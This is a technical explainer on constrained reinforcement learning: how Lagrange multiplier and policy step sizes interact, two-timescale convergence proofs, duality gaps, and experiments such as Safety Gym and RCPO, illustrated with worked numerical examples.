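# Multiplier step sizes and two-timescale learning in constrained policy optimization

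## The policy and multiplier updates in constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earned more of it. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost at or below a set limit. For example, a delivery robot might earn reward for delivering parcels and incur cost for collisions.

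A widely used family of methods multiplies the cost by a weight, subtracts the result from the reward, and adjusts the weight while the agent trains. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier, as in classical constrained optimization. The policy and the multiplier each have their own step size. Convergence proofs require the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, but a multiplier that slow can leave the agent over its cost limit for much of a run. A multiplier that changes quickly can make the cost swing back and forth across the limit, or suppress reward.

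### The constrained problem

The agent's behaviour is its policy, π_θ, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning the rule is a neural network, and θ stands for its weights. One run through the task is an episode, and the rewards along it add up to the return. Chance enters through both the policy and the environment, so training aims at the expected return, J_R. The costs along an episode add up in the same way, and J_C is their expected total. (Some versions discount later rewards and costs; the sums here are plain totals.) The situations, actions, transition probabilities and reward together make a Markov decision process. With a cost function and a limit d added, it becomes a constrained Markov decision process, the framework of Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph on the subject. With one cost, the problem reads:

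maximize J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks for comparing such methods. A robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box across a cluttered floor. Each time step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit in the experiments is 25, so a compliant policy may be unsafe 2.5% of the time. The limit applies to the average over episodes, so a policy with a cost of 50 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest complies.

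The Lagrangian folds the limit into the objective:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training looks for the θ that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. When J_C is above d, a larger λ makes L smaller, so the update raises λ. The update lowers λ when J_C is below d, to zero if necessary. Both θ and λ can stop changing only where J_C equals d, or where J_C is below d and λ is zero.

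The highest return that any policy can reach at each level of expected cost forms a frontier. Where this frontier is smooth and concave, the resting value, λ*, is its slope at the cost limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, traced the frontier for eight simulated tasks and interpreted its slope as the extra return gained by allowing one more unit of cost.

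### One training iteration

An iteration begins with data. The agent runs its current policy and records what happens; for the simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps at a time, which is 30 full episodes. The program then averages the total cost of those episodes to get an estimate, Ĵ_C, and moves the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(Ĵ_C − d))

Here η_λ is the multiplier step size. Suppose λ is 0.5, η_λ is 0.01, the limit is 25 and the batch has an average cost of 40. The violation is 15, so λ rises by 0.15 to 0.65. An average cost of 10 would instead have lowered λ from 0.5 to 0.35. The max keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe behaviour.

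Next comes the policy, which takes a step of size η_θ up the gradient of reward minus λ times cost:

θ ← θ + η_θ(∇J_R − λ∇J_C)

The limit d does not depend on θ, so it drops out of the policy update and affects behaviour only through λ.

Practical implementations replace the plain gradient step with a more stable method, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which restrains how far one batch can move the policy. For each recorded action, the program estimates a reward advantage and a cost advantage, which are how much more reward and cost followed than the policy would have produced on average. It then makes the action more likely if its reward advantage exceeds λ times its cost advantage. The source code of OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, updates λ before the policy, so the policy update uses a λ computed from the same batch. OmniSafe's guide,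 *Lagrangian Methods*, puts the λ update after the policy update, which delays the new λ's effect on the policy by one iteration.

According to the same guide, a large initial λ or a large η_λ can leave the agent with low reward, and a small value of either can leave it violating constraints. *LOCU* (2026), a more recent paper on policies with several constraints, also describes training as sensitive to the initial λ and to the relative step sizes of the two updates.

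### Learning the price instead of fixing it

Fixing λ in advance would remove the need for the second update, but the agent may then violate the constraint. OpenAI's announcement post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, the car learns to drive recklessly because doing so is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

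Ray and colleagues object more specifically that a designer cannot tell, before running the algorithm, which penalty will give the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent from learning anything. Even a fixed penalty that produces a safe final policy does not ensure that the agent is safe during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add that the pressure on cost changes as the agent gets better at earning reward, so even a lucky initial guess of λ* may not be the best value halfway through training.

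How hard is it to find a good fixed price by search? Spoor and colleagues tried 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, with ten random seeds per value. That took 2,000 of the study's 2,480 training runs. They then picked the best fixed value for each limit and compared it with the standard learned multiplier. These are the average costs over the last 5% of training on the four navigation tasks, where the limit was 25:

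| Task | Fixed λ | Learned λ |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4.75 | 19.94 |
| Goal | 25.48 | 25.52 |
| Button | 14.11 | 26.73 |
| Push | 28.05 | 25.35 |

The learned multiplier brought cost closer to the limit on three tasks and about as close on the fourth, without a search over fixed values. Spoor and colleagues attribute at least one of the fixed multiplier's misses to smoothing in their estimated frontier, which is reasonable, but anyone tuning by hand would have to work from a similarly rough curve. Being closer to the limit is not always better, though. On Circle, the fixed multiplier achieved slightly more reward (45.16 against 41.80) at about a quarter of the cost, and on the other three tasks the learned multiplier finished a little over the limit. The main reason to learn λ is that it avoids the search for a good fixed value.

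### Integral control, overshoot and oscillation

Apply the multiplier update many times and, as long as λ stays above zero, the result is a sum:

λ after k iterations = starting λ + η_λ × (sum of the k measured violations)

In control engineering, integral control means setting a control signal from the running sum of past errors. For example, a heater uses integral control if its power rises every minute in proportion to how far the room is below the target temperature. Stooke and colleagues pointed out that the standard multiplier update is integral control with the cost limit as the target. The error is the constraint violation, which is negative when cost is below the limit.

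At the constrained optimum the violation is zero, but the multiplier must usually stay positive, or the policy would start violating the constraint again. A multiplier that depended only on the current violation would fall to zero as soon as the policy met the limit. Integral control avoids this because it sets the multiplier from a running sum of violations, which retains the contribution of earlier ones.

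The drawback of this memory is that λ can overshoot. Suppose cost is above the limit and falling. The violations are shrinking but still positive, so λ keeps rising and peaks when cost reaches the limit. If that peak is above λ*, the penalty keeps pushing cost below the limit. λ then falls until cost climbs back to the limit, by which time λ may be too low.

*Overshoot* is the largest amount by which cost exceeds the limit, or λ exceeds λ*, before settling. *Oscillation* is repeated crossing of the limit, with λ and cost out of phase. Stooke and colleagues show a run with a simulated four-legged robot, under a cost limit of 200, in which cost and λ oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training. They saw oscillation, or overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. The severity of this behaviour depends partly on the step-size ratio, η_λ/η_θ.

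Simple algebra shows that the multiplier update is an integral controller. It is a stronger claim that this explains the swings in deep reinforcement learning, and later papers tend to treat it as settled. *CSPO* (2026) attributes oscillation and overshoot to integral-only updates in passing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) locates the root cause in a multiplier that lags behind disturbances while the policy changes. Both papers use the diagnosis to introduce or describe a remedy, so experiments that vary only the multiplier update provide better evidence.

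### When violations during training matter

If all training happens in a simulator, violations during training harm nobody, and only the final policy matters. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets on the job and may at first flail at random near people. Stooke and colleagues also mention wear and tear on the robot's parts. An agent that learns in the real world has already done such damage by the time its average cost settles at 25.

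For this reason, some researchers require every intermediate policy, not just the final one, to satisfy the constraint. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to do this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) by recomputing the penalty from scratch at each update. But when Ray and colleagues tested it on Safety Gym, CPO finished training with 59% of the violation of an unconstrained PPO agent, averaged over 18 environments, compared with under 3% for PPO with a learned multiplier. The agent with the multiplier also earned less reward, keeping 24% of the unconstrained return while CPO kept 78%. Ray and colleagues tuned all the methods by hand and caution that none may be at its best. They also note that agents of this type, which learn only from fresh experience, have to keep meeting unsafe events in order to learn about them. Some violation during training is therefore unavoidable for these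 agents.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring the average cost per step over the whole of training, which should be at most 25/1,000 = 0.025. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can score the same as a steady one. For example, if cost alternates between 0 and 50, the average is still 0.025. Stooke and colleagues instead add up only the excess over the limit at each iteration, so the alternating run accumulates 25 every second iteration, while a steady run at the limit accumulates nothing. The second measure is clearly more useful for judging oscillation.

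### A one-dimensional example

A small model makes the two updates easy to follow by hand. Replace the whole policy with a single number x, its expected cost per episode, and let reward depend on x alone:

J_R(x) = −(a/2)(x − x_u)²

Reward is highest at x_u = 60, the cost an agent would incur if cost were not penalized. The cost limit is 25, as in Safety Gym. The curvature, a = 0.02, determines how fast the marginal reward from cost falls as x grows.

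| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | expected cost, standing in for the policy | varies |
| x_u | reward-maximizing cost | 60 |
| d | cost limit | 25 |
| a | curvature | 0.02 |
| η_θ | policy step size | 5 |
| η_λ | multiplier step size | free to choose |
| λ* | multiplier at the constrained optimum | 0.7 |

The Lagrangian is −0.01(x − 60)² − λ(x − 25). For a fixed λ, setting its slope in x to zero gives the policy response, the cost at which training would settle under that price:

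x(λ) = x_u − λ/a = 60 − 50λ

Without a penalty, the policy settles at a cost of 60, and a multiplier of 0.35 lowers this to 42.5. Reaching the limit of 25 requires a multiplier of λ* = a(x_u − d) = 0.02 × 35 = 0.7. This is also the slope of the reward curve at the limit, so increasing the cost from 25 to 26 would raise the reward by about 0.7.

The two updates become:

λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(x − 25))

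x ← x + 5 × (0.02(60 − x) − λ)

The second line is the same as x ← x + 0.1 × (x(λ) − x), so each update closes a tenth of the gap between the current cost x and the policy response x(λ). If λ stays fixed, about seven updates halve the gap.

This model is simplified for teaching. A real policy is a neural network with thousands of weights, its expected cost can only be estimated, and no single number a describes its reward curve. On the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues found a frontier that is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond. On Button, the frontier is close to a straight line, so a would be close to zero. The model also lets x go negative, although a count of unsafe steps cannot be negative.

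The step-size ratio also depends on the units. With η_λ = 0.01, the ratio is 0.01/5 = 0.002. If cost is measured as a percentage of steps, the limit becomes 2.5 instead of 25, and reproducing the same run requires η_θ = 0.05 and η_λ = 1, which gives a ratio of 20. The agent is unchanged, so a ratio reported without its units is of little use.

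## Why convergence proofs make the multiplier the slowest variable

The classical convergence proofs require the multiplier's step size to shrink faster than the policy's. The multiplier λ then moves so slowly that the policy nearly settles for the current λ before λ changes. The point where training would settle if λ were fixed is called the policy response, and using it reduces the problem to a search for a single number, λ. The proofs' guarantees apply to the limit of an infinitely long run.

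### Step sizes that shrink

The mathematics comes from stochastic approximation, which Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, describe as a class of iterative procedures for finding the zeros of a function from noisy observations. Each update has the form

x ← x + α(k) × (h(x) + noise)

Here h is the function, α(k) is the step size at update k, and the noise averages to zero. The multiplier and policy updates in constrained policy optimization both fit this form. For the multiplier, h is the violation J_C − d, and the noise comes from estimating J_C from a limited number of episodes. For the policy, h is the gradient of the Lagrangian.

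Ordinary averaging is the simplest case. Suppose three episodes cost 40, 10 and 31, and the estimate moves towards each new cost by a fraction 1/k of the distance. It goes from 40 to 25 to 27, and 27 is the plain average of the three. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the two conditions that proofs of this kind usually place on a schedule:

- The steps add up to infinity: Σ α(k) = ∞.
- Their squares add up to something finite: Σ α(k)² < ∞.

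Without the first condition, a variable can stall before it reaches its solution. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the cost starts at 60, λ starts at 0, and the multiplier step starts at 0.01 and halves at every update. The steps then sum to 0.02. The violation starts at 35 and only shrinks, so λ can never reach 0.02 × 35 = 0.7, which is λ*. It stalls at about 0.66, and the cost stays at about 27, two units over the limit.

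The second condition limits noise. Each update adds a random error scaled by α(k), so the variance of the accumulated error grows with the sum of the squared steps. If that sum is finite, the total error from the remaining updates shrinks towards zero and the late iterates stop fluctuating. A constant step size satisfies the first condition but not the second, so the iterate keeps fluctuating around its target.

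With two variables there is a third condition, which puts them on different timescales:

η_λ(k) / η_θ(k) → 0

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) imposes all three conditions on its algorithm, RCPO. For example, the schedules η_θ(k) = k^−0.6 for the policy and η_λ(k) = k^−0.9 for the multiplier satisfy them, with the ratio η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) equal to k^−0.3.

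| Update k | Policy step | Multiplier step | Ratio | Sum of policy steps so far | Sum of multiplier steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0158 | 0.0020 | 0.126 | 38 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | 0.000004 | 0.016 | 626 | 30 |

The ratio falls slowly, taking about 4.6 million updates to reach 0.01 and ten billion to reach 0.001. Other exponents do not help much. A schedule of the form k^−p satisfies the first two conditions only if p is above 0.5 and at most 1, so the two exponents differ by less than 0.5 and the ratio always falls more slowly than k^−0.5.

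All three conditions concern the limit, so they don't restrict the step sizes at any particular update. They still hold if η_λ is multiplied by a thousand, and they allow a very bad start. If the one-dimensional example used these two schedules, the first multiplier step size would be 1 and the first violation would be 35, so λ would jump to 35, fifty times λ*. By contrast, a constant ratio of 0.001 fails the third condition, even though most practitioners would call that multiplier slow.

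### On the policy's clock, λ stands still

A convenient measure of time for each variable is the sum of its step sizes so far. Between update 1,000 and update 1,000,000 in the table, this sum grows by 588 for the policy and by 20 for the multiplier.

Around update 1,000, one unit of policy time lasts about 63 updates, and λ changes by roughly 0.126 times the violation over that unit. Around update 1,000,000, it lasts about 4,000 updates, but λ changes by only 0.016 times the violation. As the ratio of the multiplier step size to the policy step size goes to zero, the change in λ over any fixed stretch of policy time also goes to zero, so the proof can treat λ as a constant.

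With λ constant and the steps getting smaller, the policy updates trace out a smooth curve. The updates are a numerical approximation, increasingly fine, to an ordinary differential equation:

dθ/dt = ∇J_R(θ) − λ∇J_C(θ)

In the one-dimensional example, the equation becomes dx/dt = −0.02 × (x − x(λ)). The distance between the cost x and the policy response x(λ) = 60 − 50λ halves every 35 units of policy time, so x converges to x(λ). For a real policy, the parameters θ move up the gradient of the Lagrangian until the gradient vanishes. If it vanishes at only one point, θ converges to that point, θ(λ).

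### On the multiplier's clock, the policy has already settled

On the multiplier's slower timescale, the policy has ever more time to adjust during any stretch in which λ moves appreciably, so it stays close to θ(λ) throughout. Deb and Bhatnagar describe the slow variable as "quasi-static" relative to the fast one, and the fast variable as "essentially 'equilibrated'" relative to the slow one. The result resembles a nested loop that fully trains the policy before each multiplier update, although the two updates run side by side.

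The multiplier update therefore behaves as if it used the settled policy's violation:

dλ/dt = J_C(θ(λ)) − d, held at zero if it would take λ below zero

This turns out to be gradient descent on the dual function, D(λ) = max over θ of L(θ, λ). The reason is the envelope theorem. Changing λ affects D directly, because λ multiplies the violation, and indirectly, because the policy response shifts. But at the policy response the Lagrangian is flat in θ, so a small shift in θ changes it by next to nothing. Only the direct effect remains:

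D′(λ) = −(J_C(θ(λ)) − d)

The one-dimensional example confirms this. Substituting x(λ) into the Lagrangian gives D(λ) = 25λ² − 35λ, whose slope is 50λ − 35. At λ = 0.5 the settled cost is 35 and the violation is 10, and the slope is −10, the negative of the violation. The dual function has its minimum of −12.25 at λ = 0.7, which equals the reward at a cost of 25.

In this example, λ follows the differential equation dλ/dt = 35 − 50λ, whose solution rises towards 0.7 and never crosses it. The overshoot and oscillation in the previous section come from the delay between a change in λ and the policy's response, so they disappear when the timescales are completely separated.

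The main reason for putting λ on the slow side is a further benefit, the convexity of the dual function D. For any one policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ that starts at J_R when λ = 0 and falls at rate J_C − d. D(λ) is the height of the highest of these lines at λ. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so D is convex however irregular the landscape of policies is, and the multiplier cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

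The argument holds only if policy training finds the best response to each λ. If training stops at a local optimum, the multiplier updates no longer descend the dual function, so its convexity doesn't help.

### Why the dual answer is also the right answer

Minimizing the convex dual function is useful only if its minimum matches the optimum of the original problem. In general, the dual minimum is only an upper bound on the best reward that any policy that satisfies the constraints can achieve. The difference between the two is the duality gap, which can be large when the problem is non-convex.

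*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that, although constrained reinforcement learning is non-convex, its duality gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The proof uses the policy's occupation measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in this measure. The set of measures that policies can achieve is convex, so any weighted average of two achievable measures belongs to some policy.

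Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 40 and another earns 4 at a cost of 10. Averaging their occupation measures gives a policy that earns 7 at a cost of 25. Any two policies can be blended this way, so the frontier of reward against cost never falls below the straight line between two of its points. The frontier is therefore concave, and by a standard theorem the duality gap is zero.

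Averaging the weights of two neural networks would not have this effect. Paternain and colleagues instead consider how closely a network can imitate an arbitrary policy. If it can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every situation, its occupation measure differs from that policy's by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 the bound is 100ε, so little is lost if the network is flexible enough to make ε very small.

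This result shows what networks can represent, but not whether gradient steps find the right network. The paper is not quite consistent on the latter. The abstract describes convergence to the optimal solution, while the outline of the later sections refers to a "locally optimal, feasible solution". Gradient methods can support only the second description.

The zero duality gap also depends on the environment being fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies a setting where the transition probabilities are uncertain and the policy must handle the worst case. It constructs an example with a positive gap that becomes zero if and only if the uncertainty is removed. There, the multiplier updates would minimize the wrong function even with perfect timescale separation.

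### Reversing the order

Suppose instead that λ were fast and the policy slow. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so it has no unique interior optimum. If the policy is over the limit, λ grows until it reaches whatever cap the program imposes, and if the policy is under the limit, λ falls to zero. If the policy is exactly at the limit, λ stays at whatever value it already has.

The slow policy would then be updated with a multiplier that is either zero or at its cap. In the one-dimensional example, with a cap of 2 and the policy step size still at 5, one update from just above the limit cuts the cost by about 6.5. With the multiplier back at zero, the cost takes two updates to exceed the limit again, and the cycle repeats. A smaller policy step would shrink these swings, so the policy might still end up near the right cost. But this is a penalty method with a fixed maximum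 penalty coefficient. Someone has to choose a cap above λ* without knowing λ*, which is the guesswork that a learned multiplier was supposed to remove.

With a fast multiplier, the formal proof fails at an earlier point because the multiplier violates two of Deb and Bhatnagar's requirements. The fast variable must have a unique resting point for each value of the slow one, and that resting point must not change abruptly as the slow variable changes.

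In game-theoretic terms, the slow variable is the leader, and its value is chosen to account for the follower's response. A slow multiplier means minimizing over λ the best value the policy can achieve, while a slow policy means maximizing over θ the worst value λ can produce. The two games have the same value when the duality gap is zero, but the first is easier to solve. It requires a convex search over one number, whereas the second requires a search over thousands of weights, with an objective that drops sharply where the policy exceeds the constraint limit.

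Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) show in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* that their learning algorithm still converges when the policy and the network that evaluates it swap speeds. In their experiments, the swapped algorithm performed on a par with the original. The usual order amounts to policy iteration and the swapped order to value iteration, both classical methods of solving decision problems. They did not include a multiplier, so their results are not evidence for or against making λ fast.

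### From two timescales to three

Vivek Borkar, a control theorist, published the general two-timescale analysis in 1997 and applied the idea to constrained Markov decision processes in 2005. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Panda and Bhatnagar (2023) call his algorithm the first actor-critic algorithm for these processes. It used a lookup table with a separate entry for each situation, which is feasible only for small problems. In 2010, Shalabh Bhatnagar extended the approach to problems with discounted costs, using approximate value functions. He and K. Lakshmanan did the same for long-run average costs in 2012 and tested their algorithm on a routing problem.

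In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each situation under the current policy. The algorithm uses these estimates to evaluate the actor's actions. In the constrained version, the critic estimates future penalized reward, which is r − λc at each time step, where r is the reward and c is the cost, so the critic's target changes whenever the policy or λ changes.

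This calls for three speeds, with the critic fastest, the policy in the middle and the multiplier slowest. The proof applies the two-timescale argument twice:

1. On the critic's clock, both the policy and λ stand still. The critic converges to the correct values for that policy and that price, or to the nearest approximation that it can represent.
2. On the policy's clock, the critic is already accurate and λ stands still. The policy climbs the Lagrangian for that λ.
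3. On the multiplier's clock, the policy and critic have both settled, and λ follows the settled violation.

*A Policy Gradient Approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Guin and Bhatnagar, 2022) gives a compact version of this proof for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Its multiplier is negative, so the signs are reversed, but the order of the three steps is the same.

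Panda and Bhatnagar derive a finite-time rate for such an algorithm using step-size exponents of 0.4 for the critic, 0.6 for the policy and 1 for the multiplier. The critic's exponent is below 0.5, so its squared step sizes sum to infinity. The schedule that suits their finite-time bound therefore fails a condition of the classical asymptotic proof.

RCPO keeps the order of critic, policy and multiplier but allows a wider range of constraints. A critic can learn only quantities that add up step by step, which excludes some constraints, such as a limit on average motor torque. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the critic and policy on a discounted sum of penalties as a guide, and update λ using the measured value of the real constraint. Because the policy and multiplier updates now use different Lagrangians, the theorem needs an extra assumption to reconcile them.

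### What the theorems promise, and on what conditions

Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge with probability one to a fixed point, which the proof identifies as a local saddle point of the Lagrangian. At such a point, no small change in the policy improves the Lagrangian for the current λ, and λ stays constant. Much better policies may exist elsewhere. For example, a robot that has learned to stand still might satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't limit constraint violation during training or indicate how long convergence takes.

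Even this much depends on three kinds of assumption.

**Bounded iterates.** The proof requires θ and λ to stay within finite bounds for the whole run. Deb and Bhatnagar call this "a nontrivial requirement" and note that Borkar's original two-timescale analysis assumed it. They give conditions that guarantee it for any number of timescales. Roughly, the conditions require the updates to pull the variables back towards zero when their values are very large.

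The conditions hold for the one-dimensional example because the cost x can fall without limit as λ grows, and the violation then pushes λ down strongly. Real costs cannot fall without limit. In Safety Gym, for example, an episode costs between 0 and 1,000, so the violation stays within fixed bounds however large λ gets. The violation therefore becomes negligible relative to λ as λ grows, and the condition for the slowest variable fails. This may be why proofs for constrained problems generally use projection, a blunter method. Whenever λ or θ leaves a chosen range, the algorithm moves it back to the edge. Guin and Bhatnagar project both, and Panda and Bhatnagar keep their multipliers between zero and a large constant.

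The general theorem requires each λ to have a unique policy response θ(λ) that changes continuously and at a bounded rate as λ changes. No neural network literally satisfies the uniqueness condition, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the policy. Guin and Bhatnagar prove a weaker result, that the algorithm converges to a set of policies where the gradient vanishes. This is more realistic, but it weakens the claim that λ descends a dual function, since the algorithm could converge to policies with different costs for the same λ.

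**Feasible local minima.** A fixed point of the updates need not satisfy the constraint. For example, the updates stop if λ has reached its cap and the policy is at a local minimum where the cost still exceeds the limit. Tessler and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every local minimum of the cost satisfies the constraint. For RCPO, the assumption is that every local minimum of the discounted penalty satisfies the real constraint. In their torque-limit example, a policy that applies no torque minimizes both the penalty and the cost, so the assumption holds if gradient descent can always reach such a policy.

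The first and third assumptions are in tension. The feasibility argument lets the cap on λ go to infinity so that cost eventually outweighs any reward, but boundedness is easiest to prove with a finite cap. Tessler and colleagues note that if the assumption on local minima fails, the constraint acts only as a regularizing term, with the cap as its maximum strength.

How restrictive this is depends on the task. Local minima are probably feasible if a robot can always avoid cost by doing less, but they may not be if the agent must pass through high-cost behaviour to reach safe behaviour. Tessler and colleagues describe their assumption as the minimal one for a gradient method on a general constraint, which seems right, but they do not test whether it holds for the robots in their experiments.

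### A policy that never stops switching

The requirement of a continuous policy response looks like a technicality. It fails, however, in about the simplest constrained problem there is.

An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the second has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0. The limit on average cost is 0.5. If p is the probability of the first action, the expected reward and cost both equal p, and the best compliant policy is p = 0.5. The Lagrangian is

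L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.5) = p(1 − λ) + 0.5λ

The best response is p = 1 when λ is below 1 and p = 0 when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, every p is equally good. The dual function is 1 − 0.5λ up to λ = 1 and 0.5λ beyond, so its minimum is 0.5, at λ* = 1. The best compliant policy also has a reward of 0.5, so the duality gap is zero.

Now run the multiplier update with η_λ = 0.1, starting from λ = 0.98, and let the policy respond perfectly every time:

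| Update | λ | Best response p | Cost | Violation | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 | 1.03 |

The cost averages 0.5 during training, but no individual policy has a cost of 0.5. Whenever training stops, the agent either violates the limit by 0.5 or earns no reward. Slowing the multiplier to η_λ = 0.001 does not help, because the policy still switches completely at every update as λ alternates between 0.9998 and 1.0003. The policy never converges even if the step sizes shrink to zero and λ converges to 1.

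*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the general point with a robot that monitors two regions. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the task, but no fixed set of weights on the three places can ensure that the robot learns to do so. At best, the optimal policy ties with many others for the highest weighted reward, and most of the others break a constraint.

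They conclude that multiplier methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. They do prove that if the agent acts on the best response to λ while λ keeps updating, its behaviour over the whole trajectory satisfies the constraints with probability one, and its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most η_λB²/2, where B is the largest possible violation in either direction. In the two-action example B is 0.5, so with η_λ = 0.1 the shortfall is at most 0.0125. The result holds for a constant step size but assumes an exact best response to every λ and unbiased cost estimates.

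Their remedy is to train one policy that takes λ as an additional input, and to keep updating λ after training, while the robot is at work. The switching then becomes part of the solution. This is sensible for a robot that divides its time between regions, but less attractive where the constraint limits collisions and an engineer wants to certify a single policy before release.

The jump occurs because reward is a linear function of cost, with no curvature to damp the response. This probably matters beyond the example, since the frontier on the Button task is also nearly straight. In the one-dimensional example, the policy response moves by 1/a for each unit of λ, so as the curvature a approaches zero, a tiny change in λ produces a very large change in cost.

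Entropy regularization, a common addition to policy training, smooths the jump. It rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. With a bonus of τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, the best response in the two-action example becomes

p(λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ))

For τ = 0.1, raising λ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers p gradually from 0.73 to 0.27, and at λ = 1 the policy mixes the actions equally, which is the correct solution. Near λ = 1, each multiplier update with η_λ = 0.1 now removes a quarter of the remaining error, so both λ and the policy converge. The update is stable there as long as η_λ is below 8τ. This limit shrinks to zero as τ does, and the endless switching returns.

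In larger problems, smoothing usually lowers the reward the agent can earn at a given cost, because the bonus encourages it to sometimes choose actions it has learned are worse. The two-action example does not show this loss because its optimal policy happens to be as random as possible.

### RCPO's settings against its theorem

Theory papers of this kind often include experiments, whose step sizes are worth comparing with those in the proofs. Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a limit on average torque, and on a small grid world in which a Mars rover must avoid rocks.

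| | Order in the theorem | Robots | Mars rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic step size | fastest | 0.00015 | 0.0005 |
| Policy step size | middle | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Multiplier step size | slowest | 0.0000005 | 0.000025 |
| Multiplier step ÷ policy step | tends to zero | 1/600 | 1/40 |

The multiplier is nominally the slowest in both cases, as the theorem requires. However, the critic's step size is half the policy's, whereas the critic is faster in the theorem. The critic's step size multiplies a prediction error and the policy's multiplies a policy gradient, so a smaller step size does not prove that the critic learned more slowly. Still, nobody would choose these values by following the theorem. The swapped algorithm of Bhatnagar and colleagues suggests that a slow critic can be harmless, but their proof covers lookup tables and an unconstrained problem.

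The step-size schedules depart from the theorem more clearly. For the robots, the multiplier step is multiplied by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at each update. Tessler and colleagues say this decay is meant to avoid oscillations, but even with one multiplier update per sample, the step would shrink by only a tenth of one percent over a run of a million samples. Any protection against oscillation must have come from the small step itself. The appendix mentions no decay for the policy or the critic.

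If training continued forever, these settings would fail two of the three conditions. The policy's step size is constant, so the sum of its squares is infinite and the policy's noise never dies out. The multiplier's step sizes shrink geometrically and add up to only 500, so λ could in principle stall short of its target. The remaining condition would hold because the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's approaches zero, but this would take far more updates than anyone would run.

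With a torque limit of 25%, the robots' average torque at the end of training was 24% for Swimmer, 24.3% for Humanoid, 25.2% for Walker, 26% for Hopper, 26.7% for HalfCheetah and 15.2% for Ant. Three were slightly over the limit, so Tessler and colleagues describe the solutions as feasible or nearly feasible. This is a decent result for a method with no guarantee at these settings.

Ant is the exception. Its torque without a penalty was 36.7%, which suggests that the constraint matters and λ* is positive. If training had converged with a positive λ, the torque would equal the limit, but it was well below. Either λ was still falling when the run ended, or the policy had settled in a local optimum with low torque. The theorem allows the second outcome but doesn't apply to the first, because its guarantee is asymptotic and the run ended after a million samples.

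## How small the multiplier step should be in a finite run

The classical proofs require the multiplier to eventually become infinitely slower than the policy, but they do not give a value of η_λ for a run of a few hundred or a few thousand updates. Two inequalities narrow the choice. One gives the constraint violation that a small η_λ makes unavoidable, and the other shows how the best η_λ depends on the run's length.

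### The violation budget

Because the multiplier update takes the larger of zero and λ + η_λ(J_C − d), the new λ is never less than λ + η_λ(J_C − d). Adding this up over K updates and rearranging gives

sum of the K violations ≤ (λ_K − λ_0)/η_λ

The violations in this sum are signed, so an update with cost below the limit offsets one with cost above it. The two sides are equal if λ never hits zero. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) uses this inequality to bound the average cost of a run.

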